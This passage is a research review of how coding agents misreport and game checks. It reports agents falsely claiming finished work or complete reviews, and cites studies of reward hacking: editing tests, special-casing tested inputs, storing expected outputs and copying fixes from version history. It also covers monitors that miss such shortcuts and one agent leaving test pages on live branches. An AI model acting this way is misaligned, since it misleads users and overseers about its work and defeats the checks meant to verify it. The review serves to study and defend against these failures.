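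Across all the changes, 80.2% had a weak oracle or none. That figure probably overstates the problem, because an edit to an existing test file may leave good assertions outside the changed lines. The program also classified tests only by their form. It would count a true-or-false check that a list is sorted as weak, though such a check can catch real bugs. It would also count a comparison with the wrong expected value as strong. Its categories matched human labels for 87% of a sample of 384 changes. The agents are now old, and newer ones may write better tests.

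### What agents report after failed steps

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests about one codebase, such as taking an interpreter for the Lua language through five versions of its specification. Agents get two to four hours per step and start each one from their own earlier code. Hidden tests then grade the step. Over four runs per task, the models failed 65% of the steps.

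The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its budget. To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. The results for the failed steps were:

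- In 52%, the agent reported the step complete and named no shortcoming.
- In 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.
- In 3%, it cited the time budget.
- In 19%, it left no final report.

A second round of labels for 209 of the steps matched the first in 94.5% of comparisons, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are accurate.

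Agents gave the same unqualified report for 73% of the steps that passed, compared with 52% of those that failed. If we treat the report as an oracle in the earlier formula, *t* = 0.73 and *f* = 0.52. It multiplies the odds that a step is right by only 1.4, which raises the chance from 35% to 43%. A check that accepted all correct work and a tenth of wrong work would raise the chance from 35% to 84%.

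Some models' reports were more informative than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 had failed 26% of the steps it reported complete without naming a shortcoming, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports of completion were almost no evidence of success. Opus 5.5 also named a shortcoming in 68% of its failed steps, the highest share of any model.

Not every unqualified report on a failed step was false. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make code faster, and the agent passes only if its speed-up beats that of a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on those steps, the code gave correct output but was not fast enough. An agent that made a routine three times as fast and reported success may have met the request as it understood it.

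On the other steps, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One task was to build a program that lays out web pages. Claude Fable 5.1's program passed every public test but gave floating elements (boxes that text flows around) the wrong size. Two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

A false finish can also damage later work. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step, but 14% of the steps that followed a failed one. Some of that gap must come from tasks that are hard throughout, but an agent that believes the previous step is finished also has little reason to go back and repair it.

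### Forty-five failures by one agent

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined a smaller set of failures more closely. They ran Kimi K3, an open model, in a harness called openJiuwen on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. The agent failed 45 tasks. It wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 reports it said that it had verified every requirement.

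This figure covers only one pairing of model and harness, and an openJiuwen prompt may have influenced it. Before the model can finish, it is prompted to recheck every stated requirement. This happened on 54 of the 63 tasks, so the reports may partly echo the prompt's wording. The figure also covers only failures. If the agent made the same claim on the 18 tasks that it passed, the claim is no evidence of whether the work is right.

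One agent accepted a defective chip design because its own check was faulty. The chip was for a game console, and its simulated video had to exactly match a reference picture that the agent couldn't see. The agent therefore wrote a software model of the console and compared the model's output with the chip's. Real repairs reduced the mismatch by more than 99%. The agent then compared frame 60 from the model with frame 40 from the chip, found no difference and concluded that the chip was right. When the harness asked for a recheck, the agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same language model also had to build its own comparison, but it removed the last defect and passed every test.

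### False reports in real sessions

Benchmark tasks have no user who can object. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, using logs that developers had made public. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

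The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer complained, for example by announcing a successful deployment that the developer then found had failed. The figure excludes false reports that developers fixed without comment or never noticed, so it doesn't measure how many sessions contained one.

Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share about misreporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more reliably than honest reports. A shift toward command-line sessions over the same period could also explain at least part of the rise, because misreporting made up 27% of episodes in those sessions and 20% in code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either kind of session.

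Yang, He and colleagues started from the complaints about misreporting and kept the cases in which the agent later admitted its mistake. They compared 339 false or unsupported claims with the records of the work, and two of them classified the claims independently. They found that 69.3% overstated task success:

- 110 claims announced that something was complete when a required part was missing.
- 71 promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle.
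- 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked.

A few claims fell under more than one heading. In an example of the last kind, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it in isolation with a simulated client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it in the real application, and it hung.

Only 21 of the 339 false claims (6%) misreported the outcome of a check. The agent had usually done some real work, often including a real check, and drew too broad a conclusion from it.

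This sample included only wrong claims, so the 69.3% describes the kinds of mistake that users notice and agents admit. To estimate how often reports go wrong, Yang, He and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. This figure is a better guide to everyday use, but it includes slips such as a miscounted list of files, so it isn't a rate of premature completion.

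### Reviews with unread files

An agent can easily tell whether it has opened a file, even when it can be hard to determine whether code is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this to test agents' reporting separately from their programming skill. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent or one of its helpers saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

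By this lenient measure, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with 12 models. A language model then compared the final reports with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the unread files, and in 19.6% it admitted that it had not read everything.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

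This study counts all runs, not just failures, which avoids one of the problems with the other samples. But it uses only five scenarios, and the researchers made them large and intricate because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary reviews.

AI companies look for false success reports too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The cards show that both companies know of the problem, but not how often their models falsely report success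 in normal use.

OpenAI had tried to train this behaviour out of an earlier model, o3. It blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, so it trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that change. In 48.4% of the runs where they left the review incomplete, they claimed to have completed it. In 93.6% of those runs, they either made that claim or did not mention the gap.

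### Missing, unused and dismissed oracles

An agent may finish too early because no oracle covered the requirement, because it didn't run an oracle that did, or because it saw a bad result and explained it away. Supplying an oracle solves the problem only in the first case.

The console-chip task had no oracle available to the agent, because only the grader had the reference picture. Agents on Terminal-Bench generally have to write their own test of whether their work is acceptable. The successful run on the same task shows that an agent can still succeed this way, but the result depends on how good its test is.

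Cases where an agent had an oracle but didn't use it are easier to find. In the records behind *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a coding assistant, agents ran no style or type checks on seven of the ten tasks that changed code. Zeng and colleagues found that runs that passed a step differed from those that failed it mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task about TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run found an independent test suite in the local package store, built it and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code against only one existing TLS program. In the file reviews, an agent could have compared the list of files with the ones it had opened.

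The results that agents dismiss can look reasonable at the time. On one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written itself, even though this contradicted the written standard in its workspace. In one of Gao's cases, an agent reported a fix even though its edit had broken a function that the test runner also used, which kept the tests from starting.

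None of these studies sorts a random sample of failures into the three causes, so the relative frequency of the causes is uncertain. Only Li and colleagues give a usable count of dismissed results. In three of the 35 failures with a final report, the agent had seen a discrepancy and blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test script. In all three, the grader failed the work on that point. In the other 32, the agent apparently saw nothing wrong, which suggests that oracles were missing or unused. With so few cases, the true share of this agent's failures that involve a dismissed result could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%.

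In 26% of failed steps, by contrast, agents saw evidence of a problem and reported it honestly, but stopped anyway. A user would at least know that the work was unfinished.

Benchmark designers hide the decisive tests on purpose, so agents lack an oracle more often in benchmarks than they would in a company with a good test suite. In such a company, the larger problem is probably that agents don't use the oracles they have, though seven tasks from one assistant are thin evidence for this.

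Studying only failed runs can also mislead us about what causes failure. Such a sample usually leaves out runs in which an agent rightly ignored an unreliable test or skipped a check that would have passed, so it can't show how much dismissing a result or skipping a check raises the risk of failure.

Counts of false success reports also include tasks with faulty grading. When a faulty test rejects correct work, the agent's accurate report of success is counted as false. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third of the hardest ones as broken.

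### More work after a passing test

Agents often keep working after their tests pass, to little effect, so telling them to keep working may not fix early stopping. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and graded the patch at each stage with the held-out tests. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In Mini-SWE-agent, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80% to 87% of them the agent then submitted the patch it already had.

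They also tried stopping the agent once the same patch had passed its tests twice. In a planned repeat on 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point, though the data could not rule out a loss of more than two points. The work that early stopping cuts off is more useful in some set-ups than in others. The same model changed its patch after a pass in 40% of the stopped runs in the SWE-agent harness, compared with 10% in Mini-SWE-agent, and early stopping lowered the resolve rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 points in Mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

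An agent can keep working longer than it needs to pass its own tests and still stop before it has finished the task. Rerunning tests that already pass gives it almost no new information about what those tests don't cover.

### Harnesses that refuse the stop

When agents skip an oracle or dismiss its result, a harness can run the check itself and refuse to accept the work as finished until it passes. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes such a harness for an agent that writes computer-checked mathematics. Any edit cancels the previous compiler result, so a pass counts only for the code that was compiled. When the agent tries to finish a proof, the harness compiles the file and checks that each requested theorem has a proof. If something is missing, the harness sends the agent a specific message and the loop continues. Three replies in a row without an action end the run as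 a failure, which prevents an endless exchange of messages between the harness and the model.

Asking the agent to check its own work helps much less. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of prompting or organising checks, using seven models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points for each group of designs, and the cost relative to the same agent without them.

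| Intervention | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost, Terminal-Bench | Relative cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Agent sent back when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 | up to 1.56 |
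| Review by a separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

After a turn in which they edited code, agents working without any intervention ran a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run only 6% to 14% of the time. These figures overstate the problem, because an agent can sensibly make several edits before testing them together.

The designs that sent the agent back let it check its work again but gave it no outside verdict. Sometimes this was enough, and the best of these designs nearly matched the critic on SWE-bench Verified. But rechecking can also do damage. On a task about deploying a website from several branches, Kimi K2.7 Code responded by publishing test pages to the live branches and left them there. Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen's request for a recheck led to extra testing but did not decide the outcome of any pair of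 runs they compared.

The critic was a cheap model that started without the agent's history, read the task and ran its own checks. On one task, an agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log files. Its own tests passed, but the critic tried a line with the date before the network address and found that the pattern missed the date, so the agent fixed it. Unlike a request to look again, this kind of finding gives the agent a specific failure to fix. The critic came from the same family as two of the models, and both improved clearly with it on Terminal-Bench, so a reviewer that starts without the agent's history may help even when it comes from the same model family.

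These gains come from a small set of tasks, so one extra success raises a model's score by more than a point. They are improvements in finished work and do not measure how often agents still stopped too early.

There is less direct evidence on what happens when an outside check decides whether an agent can stop. PerfAgent refused its agent's first submission, but it also gave the agent profiles, so its results can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the profiles. In ExecCritic, the repair agent did worse with weak tests than with no tests, so an outside check can do harm if it rejects correct work.

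A gate can also deteriorate as the project changes around it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) discusses this problem and proposes a design in which only the gate's verdict, never the agent's claim, can mark work as done. Nobody may notice when a gate starts to accept bad work, although somebody complains when it starts to reject good work. The paper proposes rerunning a fixed set of examples through each gate at successive versions of the project to check whether it still catches the same faults.

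Another option is to check the agent's report instead of its code. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their random sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can show that an agent never ran a test it mentions, or that the test covered less than the report implies. It would not catch a claim based on a passing test with a wrong expected value, unless something else in the record exposed the mistake.

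## Experiments with held-out tests and proofs: passing the check without doing the job

A harness that makes an agent retry until a check passes will accept the first program that passes, whether or not it does the job. If a wrong program that passes is easier to write than a correct one, the agent will usually write it first. The loop is therefore a search for gaps in the check as well as for correct code, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

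Researchers can measure how much better a program fits the visible tests than the requirements behind them by also running held-out tests of the same requirements. A program that meets the specification should pass about the same share of both sets. If it passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, the gap is 40 percentage points.

### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks designed around this gap. In each task, the agent gets a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and has to write a whole program. The smallest program is a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

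The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference version passes both sets of tests.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was still 43 to 48 points, depending on how the harness chose which version to extend. Even the strongest model had a gap, and weaker models tended to have larger ones.

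The gap also grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points below 10,000 lines and 100 points above 25,000. Zhao and colleagues explain that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. In their own tasks, the long programs have nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, 54 on average compared with 53. The trend may therefore reflect having fewer tests per line of code as much as any change in how agents behave on long tasks.

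In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns from a join. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It also wrote a version that stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the versions, ranked them by visible score and so kept the lookup version.

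More search did not close the gap, and widened it in several set-ups. Zhao and colleagues found the same in an earlier study of GPU routines. The agent saw how fast a routine ran alone, and the researchers then timed the training of a whole model that used it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The share of routines that were faster alone but not in the full model was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhao and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. But that count would include a real improvement to a routine that takes up 1% of training time, because its effect on the whole would be too small to measure.

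A gap can also arise when the tests leave out a kind of input. Zhao and colleagues graded a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. During development, its tests were a suite of valid C programs from the GCC compiler. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures were invalid programs that it compiled when it should have rejected them. The 83.3% is inflated because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the GCC suite used during development. Without those, the score would be about 66%.

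### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that an agent cannot pass by following the specification. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and had a language model change the tests. One version has a single wrong expected value, and the other adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they removed any changed test that the developers' fix or the unrepaired code still passed, which left 349 tasks.

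The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly broken its instructions.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. With contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The shortcuts were to edit the tests, treat the tested case specially, or interfere with the comparison between actual and expected values. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of shortcuts. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

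How often a model passes contradictory checks also depends on its instructions. On the short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strict one. For o3, the strict prompt reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so the strict prompt seems to do little harm. But it had much less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

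Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person helped more. In the main experiment, the harness kept reporting failures and asking for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues added the option to stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed far less. A harness that keeps asking for another attempt should probably include this option, because otherwise an agent facing a faulty test can only keep failing or take a shortcut.

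Newer models do somewhat better on a similar test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a 2026 system card from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt included a warning against it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The problems are not the ImpossibleBench tasks, so these rates are not comparable with those above.

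### Answers left within reach

Impossible tasks don't show how often agents take shortcuts when honest work could succeed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for shortcuts in 3,810 passing runs on five ordinary benchmarks. Language-model judges read the record of each run and confirmed a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly used a concrete way around the task, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

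On SWE-bench Pro, the most common route was the project's version history, where agents could find the developers' solution. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing run contained a confirmed violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 |
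| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

The sharp fall in violations in the newest models also appears when two models are compared on the same tasks. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the version history and the internet, so the fall may reflect different set-ups as well as better behaviour. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had used a shortcut on 12 of them, so part of Fable 5's higher score apparently came from copying.

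The rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, under 5% for the Claude models and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ExecCritic results for GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro could also include copied fixes, unless ExecCritic's harness blocked the agents' access to the history.

### Gaming and honest mistakes

An agent that memorises the visible tests and an agent that overlooks how two features interact can produce the same gap between visible and held-out test scores. The cause hardly matters for grading. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a benchmark's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. But the right remedy depends on the cause, because blocking access to the tests won't help an agent that misunderstood the task.

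Held-out tests alone can't distinguish deliberate exploits from incomplete work. Zhao and colleagues sorted the SpecBench programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures were edge cases the agent had missed or features that worked only in isolation. Their name for the measure, "reward hacking gap", is misleading because it mostly measures incomplete work, which would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps.

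*SWE-ABS* (2026) shows how many false passes can occur even when agents don't fit their patches to the tests. It adds tests to SWE-bench Verified, whose original tests were also hidden from the agents. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-5.2's from 69.0% to 51.6%, so about 22% to 25% of the patches that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. Some of the added tests may reject correct fixes, as some of the original ones do, so the share of these patches that are actually wrong could be lower.

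ImpossibleBench separates the causes better, because honest work should fail its altered tests, but a pass still doesn't prove intent to cheat. In one Django task, the altered test required an outdated setting to take priority over its replacement. Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and a second model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

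The audit by Luo and colleagues addresses intent most directly, but it relies on judgement. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, deliberate violations and other unearned passes, and they disagreed on eight. The automatic judges agreed with both researchers on the other 31. An agent's written reasoning does not always reveal intent either. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive in their reasoning.

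### Stronger tests and their costs

Write-protecting the tests prevents the false passes that come from editing them. Zhong and colleagues did this by restoring the original tests before grading. It worked particularly well for Opus 4.1, whose false passes came mostly from editing tests, but it cannot stop code that treats the tested cases specially. Write protection is easy to set up, though it also prevents the agent from correcting a wrong test or updating one that the requested change has made obsolete.

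A harness also has to keep agents from reaching the answers, and blocking one route is not enough. One repair by Luo and colleagues blocked the recorded exploit, but an agent could still reach the same solution another way. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and audited those runs too. After the final repairs to their three test cases, no agent reached the protected answer.

Hiding all the tests lowered the pass rate on ImpossibleBench almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had lost the feedback. A common compromise is to show some tests and hold out others, which exposes work that fits only the visible ones. Someone then has to write and maintain two sets, and the held-out set must not require anything that isn't in the specification.

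Held-out tests also lose their value if the harness reports each failure, because the agent may then repair only the reported cases. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose returning only a failing input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it breaks, while keeping the test itself hidden. The agent should still gain information about the tests this way, but more slowly.

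A separate author for the tests can remove false passes that come from the first agent's blind spots. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and compared two sets of tests. A verifier agent that started without the builder's history found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and the difference was statistically significant. The cost was an extra agent and a few wrong tests that rejected correct behaviour. (Freezing the tests, as ExecCritic does, would make such errors harder to correct.)

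A verifier model from another company found no additional faults. The choice of model may still matter, because the builder's programs were correct before the researchers planted the faults. The experiment tested whether the verifier noticed cases that the builder had not thought to test, so the builder and verifier had no shared misreading that a different model could have exposed. Ghanem points out that models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, and cites two 2026 studies in which programs by different coding agents often failed together.

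More varied inputs remove false passes that come from thin coverage. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Their explanation is that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked feedback, and do little for one that finds the combinations too hard.

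If a reference program is available, the harness can easily generate new inputs for every run, which makes stored answers useless. Otherwise, the main work is finding the correct answers for the extra inputs.

Asking the agent to review its own work is a poor substitute. In the GPU study, Zhao and colleagues sometimes interrupted the agent to ask whether it was exploiting the measurement. With a 15% chance of an interruption after each step, the share of false improvements fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but with a 10% or 20% chance the share did not fall. On a second set of problems, a review after every apparent gain raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

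### Faster functions with a proof

All of these defences still check a finite number of inputs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, required agents to prove that a faster function behaves like the original on every valid input. They cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU routines that one test-based harness had accepted.

The agent works in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. It receives a function *f* and must write a faster function *f′* and a proof that *f(x)* = *f′(x)* for every input *x*. Lean's proof checker checks the proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent cannot change the original function or add an extra assumption. A separate program then times both functions on inputs the agent has not seen.

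The original function, *f*, serves as the specification. In most verified programming, someone first has to specify the desired behaviour formally, which is difficult. Here *f* already gives an output for every valid input, including odd cases nobody would have thought to write down. Storing the answers to a few known inputs would not help an agent prove correctness, because it would still have to prove that its version matched *f* on all the others.

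One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting items from a list. The original tries both keeping and skipping each item, which makes about a billion combinations for 30 numbers in increasing order. The agent's version fills a table with the best length starting at each position, which takes fewer than a thousand steps for the same list. It ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the researchers' inputs. The proof was the hard part. The original tracks the last number it chose, while the table is organised by position, so the agent had to prove an intermediate result that connects the two.

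Ye and colleagues tested one agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't show how other agents compare. They first gave it 189 standalone functions from Verina, a benchmark of Lean programs. Few real applications exist in Lean, so they also had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, then asked Codex to speed up 17 of the translations. In the table, a speed-up below 1 means a slowdown.

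| Comparison | Number faster | Average speed-up (geometric mean) | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone functions, new against old | 156 of 189 | 1.85 | 1.12 |
| Functions in applications, new against translated | 92 of 92 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Whole applications, new against translated | 47 of 51 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Whole applications, new against the original program | 3 of 51 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

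Of the 156 successes, only 71 made a function more than 1.25 times as fast, and only 38 more than twice as fast. Ye and colleagues timed each pair of functions nine times in alternating order because an earlier study had measured an average speed difference of 12% between identical programs. The largest speed-up, 128,292×, came from replacing a loop that adds numbers with a formula. Such gains are possible because the Verina functions were written more for correctness than for speed, and carefully tuned code would offer fewer.

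The 92 out of 92 counts only finished rewrites, so it is not a success rate. Whole applications gained much less than the rewritten functions because the rest of each program ran unchanged. An overall speed-up of 1.12 is about what we would expect if those functions took up 23% of the running time. The agent chose them by reading the code. Profiles might have led it to more important functions, as they did for PerfAgent, and Ye and colleagues suggest testing this.

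The last row shows the largest practical drawback, which is speed. Even after optimisation, the Lean translations took on average nearly seven times as long to run as the original C programs. For some Rust programs, Ye and colleagues suggest avoiding this slowdown by using an existing tool to translate the code into Lean for the proof, while still running the Rust version.

Proofs also limit what the agent can change. The experiment excluded code that reads files or uses a network. Strict equality is too demanding for some numerical code, because adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit. When a proof fails, the agent can't tell whether its function is wrong or its proof is incomplete, so it may abandon a correct improvement. Ye and colleagues did not run the agent without the proof requirement, so the number of improvements lost this way is unknown.

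### The limits of a correct proof

A function proved equal to the original keeps the original's mistakes. If a tax function uses last year's rate, every replacement proved equal to it will use last year's rate too. The translated applications had the same problem. Across all 40 programs that Ye and colleagues translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. If a translation lacks a rare option, a proved rewrite of it will also lack that option.

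Sion and April use four letters to describe the missing step. *R* is what people want, *S* is the written specification, *W* is a set of assumptions about where the program will run, and *P* is the program. People get what they want if *P* satisfies *S* and if *S* and *W* together guarantee *R*. A proof about the code can establish only the first condition, because *R* exists in people's heads and in their reactions when they see the program work.

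When the task is to make code faster, the second step is often safe to assume, because people already use the old program and mostly want it to keep behaving the same way. A bug fix can't use the old version as the reference, so someone has to decide what the right behaviour is before an agent can prove anything about it.

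## Reports from long projects run against a strong oracle

Most benchmark tasks take an agent minutes or hours. In 2026 engineers published accounts of projects in which agents worked for days or weeks, checking their code against a large test suite or an existing program. These accounts are useful for learning how a team built its oracle, what the work cost and what went wrong. They are poor evidence that the oracle caused the success, because nobody repeated a project without its oracle and teams are more likely to write up projects that worked. Several of the writers also work for companies that sell coding agents.

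### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which sells Claude. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families.

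The harness did little to manage the agents. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. Before starting a task, an agent added a file with the task's name to the shared project, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose another. When a session ended, an endless loop started a new one, so no agent could end the project by declaring it finished. One agent did stop its own loop by accidentally killing the process that ran it.

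Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback. He argues that the verifier must be "nearly perfect", because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source packages with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. The agents wrote the code without supervision, but he kept improving the oracle as they worked.

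Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with automatic tests on each commit (a saved set of changes) and stricter rules to block commits that broke existing code. He gives no figures on how well this worked, and blocking bad commits doesn't ensure that the agents can write good ones. His list of the compiler's remaining problems still includes new features and fixes that "frequently broke existing functionality".

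### Splitting the kernel's single verdict

A suite of separate tests is easy to divide among agents because each can take a different failing test. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because, although it has thousands of source files, the finished kernel either works or it doesn't. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

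Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. Files from two compatible compilers can go into one kernel, so a new test harness could mix them:

1. Choose some of the kernel's files at random. Compile those with the new compiler and the rest with GCC.
2. Run the resulting kernel. If it works, the new compiler's bug is not in the chosen files.
3. If the kernel fails, recompile some of the chosen files with GCC and try again, to narrow down which of them caused the failure.

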